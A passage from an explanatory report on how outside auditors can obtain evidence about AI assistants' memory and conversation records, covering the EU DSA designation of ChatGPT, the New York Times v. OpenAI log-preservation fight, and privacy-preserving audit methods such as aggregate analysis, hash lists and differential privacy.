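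The Digital Services Act (DSA) provides for outside access to data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The company must pay for a yearly independent audit and give data to researchers vetted by a national regulator who study systemic risks, such as those to public health, minors or mental well-being. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline for compliance at the end of December, so no researcher has yet been able to use the DSA to obtain data on ChatGPT.

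It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it rests on search, while many conversations involve no search. They argue that ordinary chat may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Researchers who want data on memory can also argue that it is relevant even if the designation covers only search, because OpenAI states that ChatGPT can use memory to write its search queries. Researchers who have not been vetted can get only data that is publicly accessible on the interface, which will contain almost nothing about private memories.

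In the United States, the closest rules are state laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly as a system that retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the relationship. It requires operators to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without personal details. These reports won't show how often operators failed to refer users who needed help. Neither law requires a company to keep conversations or open them to auditors. Whether a general assistant counts as a companion depends on how a court reads the definitions.

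### The fight over ChatGPT's deleted conversations

In an American copyright case, a court wanted records that users had deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers brought related cases. One question was how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the evidence was in users' conversations.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said it would do so without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it. The court later clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

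In its filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order to preserve user data disregarded users' privacy decisions and that no evidence justified it. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

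The two sides then negotiated an end to the order, and the duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. For four and a half months, the order had prevented most ordinary users, who were not parties to the case, from having their data permanently deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, report that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving data from certain agreed accounts. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data.

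The purpose was to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The main evidence ended up being a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which excluded deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The court also ordered a separate sampling exercise to examine the effect of deletion, but the public version of the publishers' filing redacts the result. Stein's inference is plausible and was enough for a preservation order, but nobody outside the case can tell whether deletion biased the evidence, or by how much.

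The surviving chats were also hard to sample. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI replaced over a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 after a processing error. They argue that this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. Replacing missing records restores a sample's size without restoring its original mix of conversations. An auditor can avoid this problem by having the company copy the conversations on the day the sample is drawn, and should count any missing ones rather than accept substitutes.

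Privacy protection caused a further problem. OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that handing over 20 million conversations was out of proportion to the needs of the case. It delivered them in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March 2026 she ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

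The publishers now want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order, and that it told the court it could not search its logs when it could. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Whoever is right, the publishers could call on lawyers, experts and a judge, yet they still spent two years arguing about which records existed. A safety auditor who can rely only on the company's cooperation is in a much weaker position.

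The case also strengthens the argument for deletion, because a company cannot promise that only auditors will ever see an archive. If OpenAI had kept every memory snapshot for safety audits, the publishers could have asked for those too.

### Evidence without the raw records

Companies can give auditors evidence without handing over conversations. Each method leaves something that the auditor has to take on trust:

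| Method | What the auditor can verify | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate analysis by a model | How common a subject or failure is in large groups, if the totals are honest | That the company included every conversation and the model labelled them correctly |
| Secure room | What individual records contain, and any count based on them | That the room holds complete, unaltered records |
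| Consented donation | What the assistant stored about the donors, and how a model responds to it | That the exports are complete and the donors resemble other users |
| Synthetic profiles matched to real ones | How a model treats those profiles, in a test that anyone can repeat | That the profiles match real users, including the unusual ones |
| Auditor's test on the company's side | Whether planted accounts give the expected results | That the company ran the same test on its real users |

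Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, analyzes conversations in aggregate. A model extracts the subject and other features of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model describes each group without personal details. Clio drops groups with too few people. Anthropic reported that Clio recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy in a test on invented conversations whose subjects were known. An auditor could use such a system to learn what people ask about after an assistant has recorded that they have a health condition. But the minimum group size that protects people in small groups can also hide the worst-affected users. If the minimum were 100 people, a failure that affected 30 would not appear.

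In a secure room, the auditor reads the records on machines that someone else controls. The copyright case shows what can go wrong when the developer controls them. OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and stopped searches that were running, and that its engineers later erased their programs and results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives a different account of the erasure, saying that the Times had requested a change to the machine, was wrongly storing its searches on a temporary drive, and only needed to run them again. If a third party ran the room, it could keep its own log of who changed what, which would have settled this dispute.

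An outside auditor alone can't tell whether the developer left records out. To make omissions visible, the developer could publish a daily list of hashes, one for each conversation, and the auditor could later pick entries at random and ask to see the text. The auditor would notice if the text was missing or no longer matched its hash. The developer should mix a random number into each hash and destroy that number when the user deletes the conversation, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about what the conversation said. The auditor would still know how many conversations had been deleted.

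The auditor can check that the list was complete by looking for conversations from their own test accounts. If the company had left out 5% of conversations at random, 60 test conversations would give a 95% chance that at least one was missing. This works only if the company can't recognise the test accounts.

Asking users to donate their records depends least on the company's cooperation, because Europeans have a right to a copy of their data. The ChatGPT memory study obtained its 80 users' records this way. The auditor can then put those memories into any model and repeat the test. But an export may leave out what the system retrieved for a particular answer. A donor's conversations also often contain facts about friends or relatives who never agreed to share them. Donors can later withdraw their records, so the collection may shrink between audits.

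Synthetic profiles avoid that problem because they belong to no real person who could ask for their deletion. But they can misstate how often facts occur together. Suppose 2% of users have mentioned an eating disorder and 10% ask for diets. A generator that matched each share separately would give both to 0.2% of its profiles. If half of the people with an eating disorder ask for diets, the true figure is 1%, and the test would understate the size of the group at risk fivefold. A generator that copied every rare combination would fix this, but some of its profiles might describe real people.

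The company can also run the auditor's test itself. The auditor sends the questions, the judge's instructions and the code. The company runs the test with and without snapshots of real users' memories, and returns only the totals. This measures the effect of memory on real users without any outsider reading a conversation. Sheahan and Carroll handled ChatGPT's private conversations in a similar way, publishing only totals and statistical comparisons.

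Totals can still reveal individuals. If one total covers all users and another covers everyone except one woman, the difference shows whether she received a harmful answer. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. If D and D′ are two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, a method M satisfies it when, for every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

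A small ε means the result barely depends on any one person. For a count of users with at least one harmful answer, the company can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 users when ε = 0.1. This hardly matters if the true count is 2,000, but if only ten people share a rare and dangerous kind of memory, the noise is larger than the group. Each further question also weakens the protection, so the auditor can ask only a limited number.

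Running the test on the company's side seems the best choice for an audit of memory, because it is the only method in the table that applies the product's own retrieval to a large random sample of real memories without showing them to anyone new. It also requires the most trust, though the auditor can reduce the trust needed by planting accounts with known memories among the users and having a third party watch the test run. A few hundred donated histories would provide a separate check on the totals.

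### After a user deletes their data

Users' deletions limit what an auditor can still reproduce, and the controls are easy to misunderstand. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Deleting a saved memory leaves the conversation in place, and "Don't mention this again" deletes neither.

If the man had deleted only the March conversation, the auditor could still have tested how the assistant retrieved and used the entry about his tablets. But the auditor could not have checked whether the assistant recorded the man's words accurately when it wrote the entry, because nobody could have shown that he had only been wondering.

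If he had deleted only the entry, the company could have rerun the writing step on the March conversation. That would show what today's system saves, which may differ from what it saved in March. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, so its staff may still be able to examine the original entry for a short time.

If he had deleted both, no one could reconstruct or rerun the answer after the same 30 days, which is also OpenAI's limit for erasing deleted chats. FORGETMENOT found facts still present 48 hours after deletion, well within that limit. The company would still have the model, the standing instructions, the retrieval rule and the judge, none of which belong to the user. It would also have any totals it had already calculated.

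Deletions also affect comparisons between audits. Suppose a company replays the histories of 1,000 users, 20 of whom are badly affected, and finds that the assistant fails on 0.5% of answers. Before the next audit, 50 users delete their data, including 10 of the badly affected. The assistant hasn't changed, but it now fails on 0.31% of answers and appears to have improved. The auditor should therefore recalculate the first result for the 950 remaining users, which is possible only if the company kept each user's grades separately until that user deleted their data.

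A company that finds a serious failure can save the test before the records expire. It would write an invented history to match the real one, for example about a woman who wonders whether she still needs her thyroid tablets, and run the same test on both. If the assistant fails in about 30% of 200 answers to each, the difference between the failure rates has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough for checking a repair. Someone should also confirm that the invented history doesn't identify the man. The company can then delete his history and keep the invented one for as long as it likes. The invented history wouldn't help him in court, though, because it can't prove what the assistant told him. He would need a copy of his own history for that, and he would have to request it before deleting the original.
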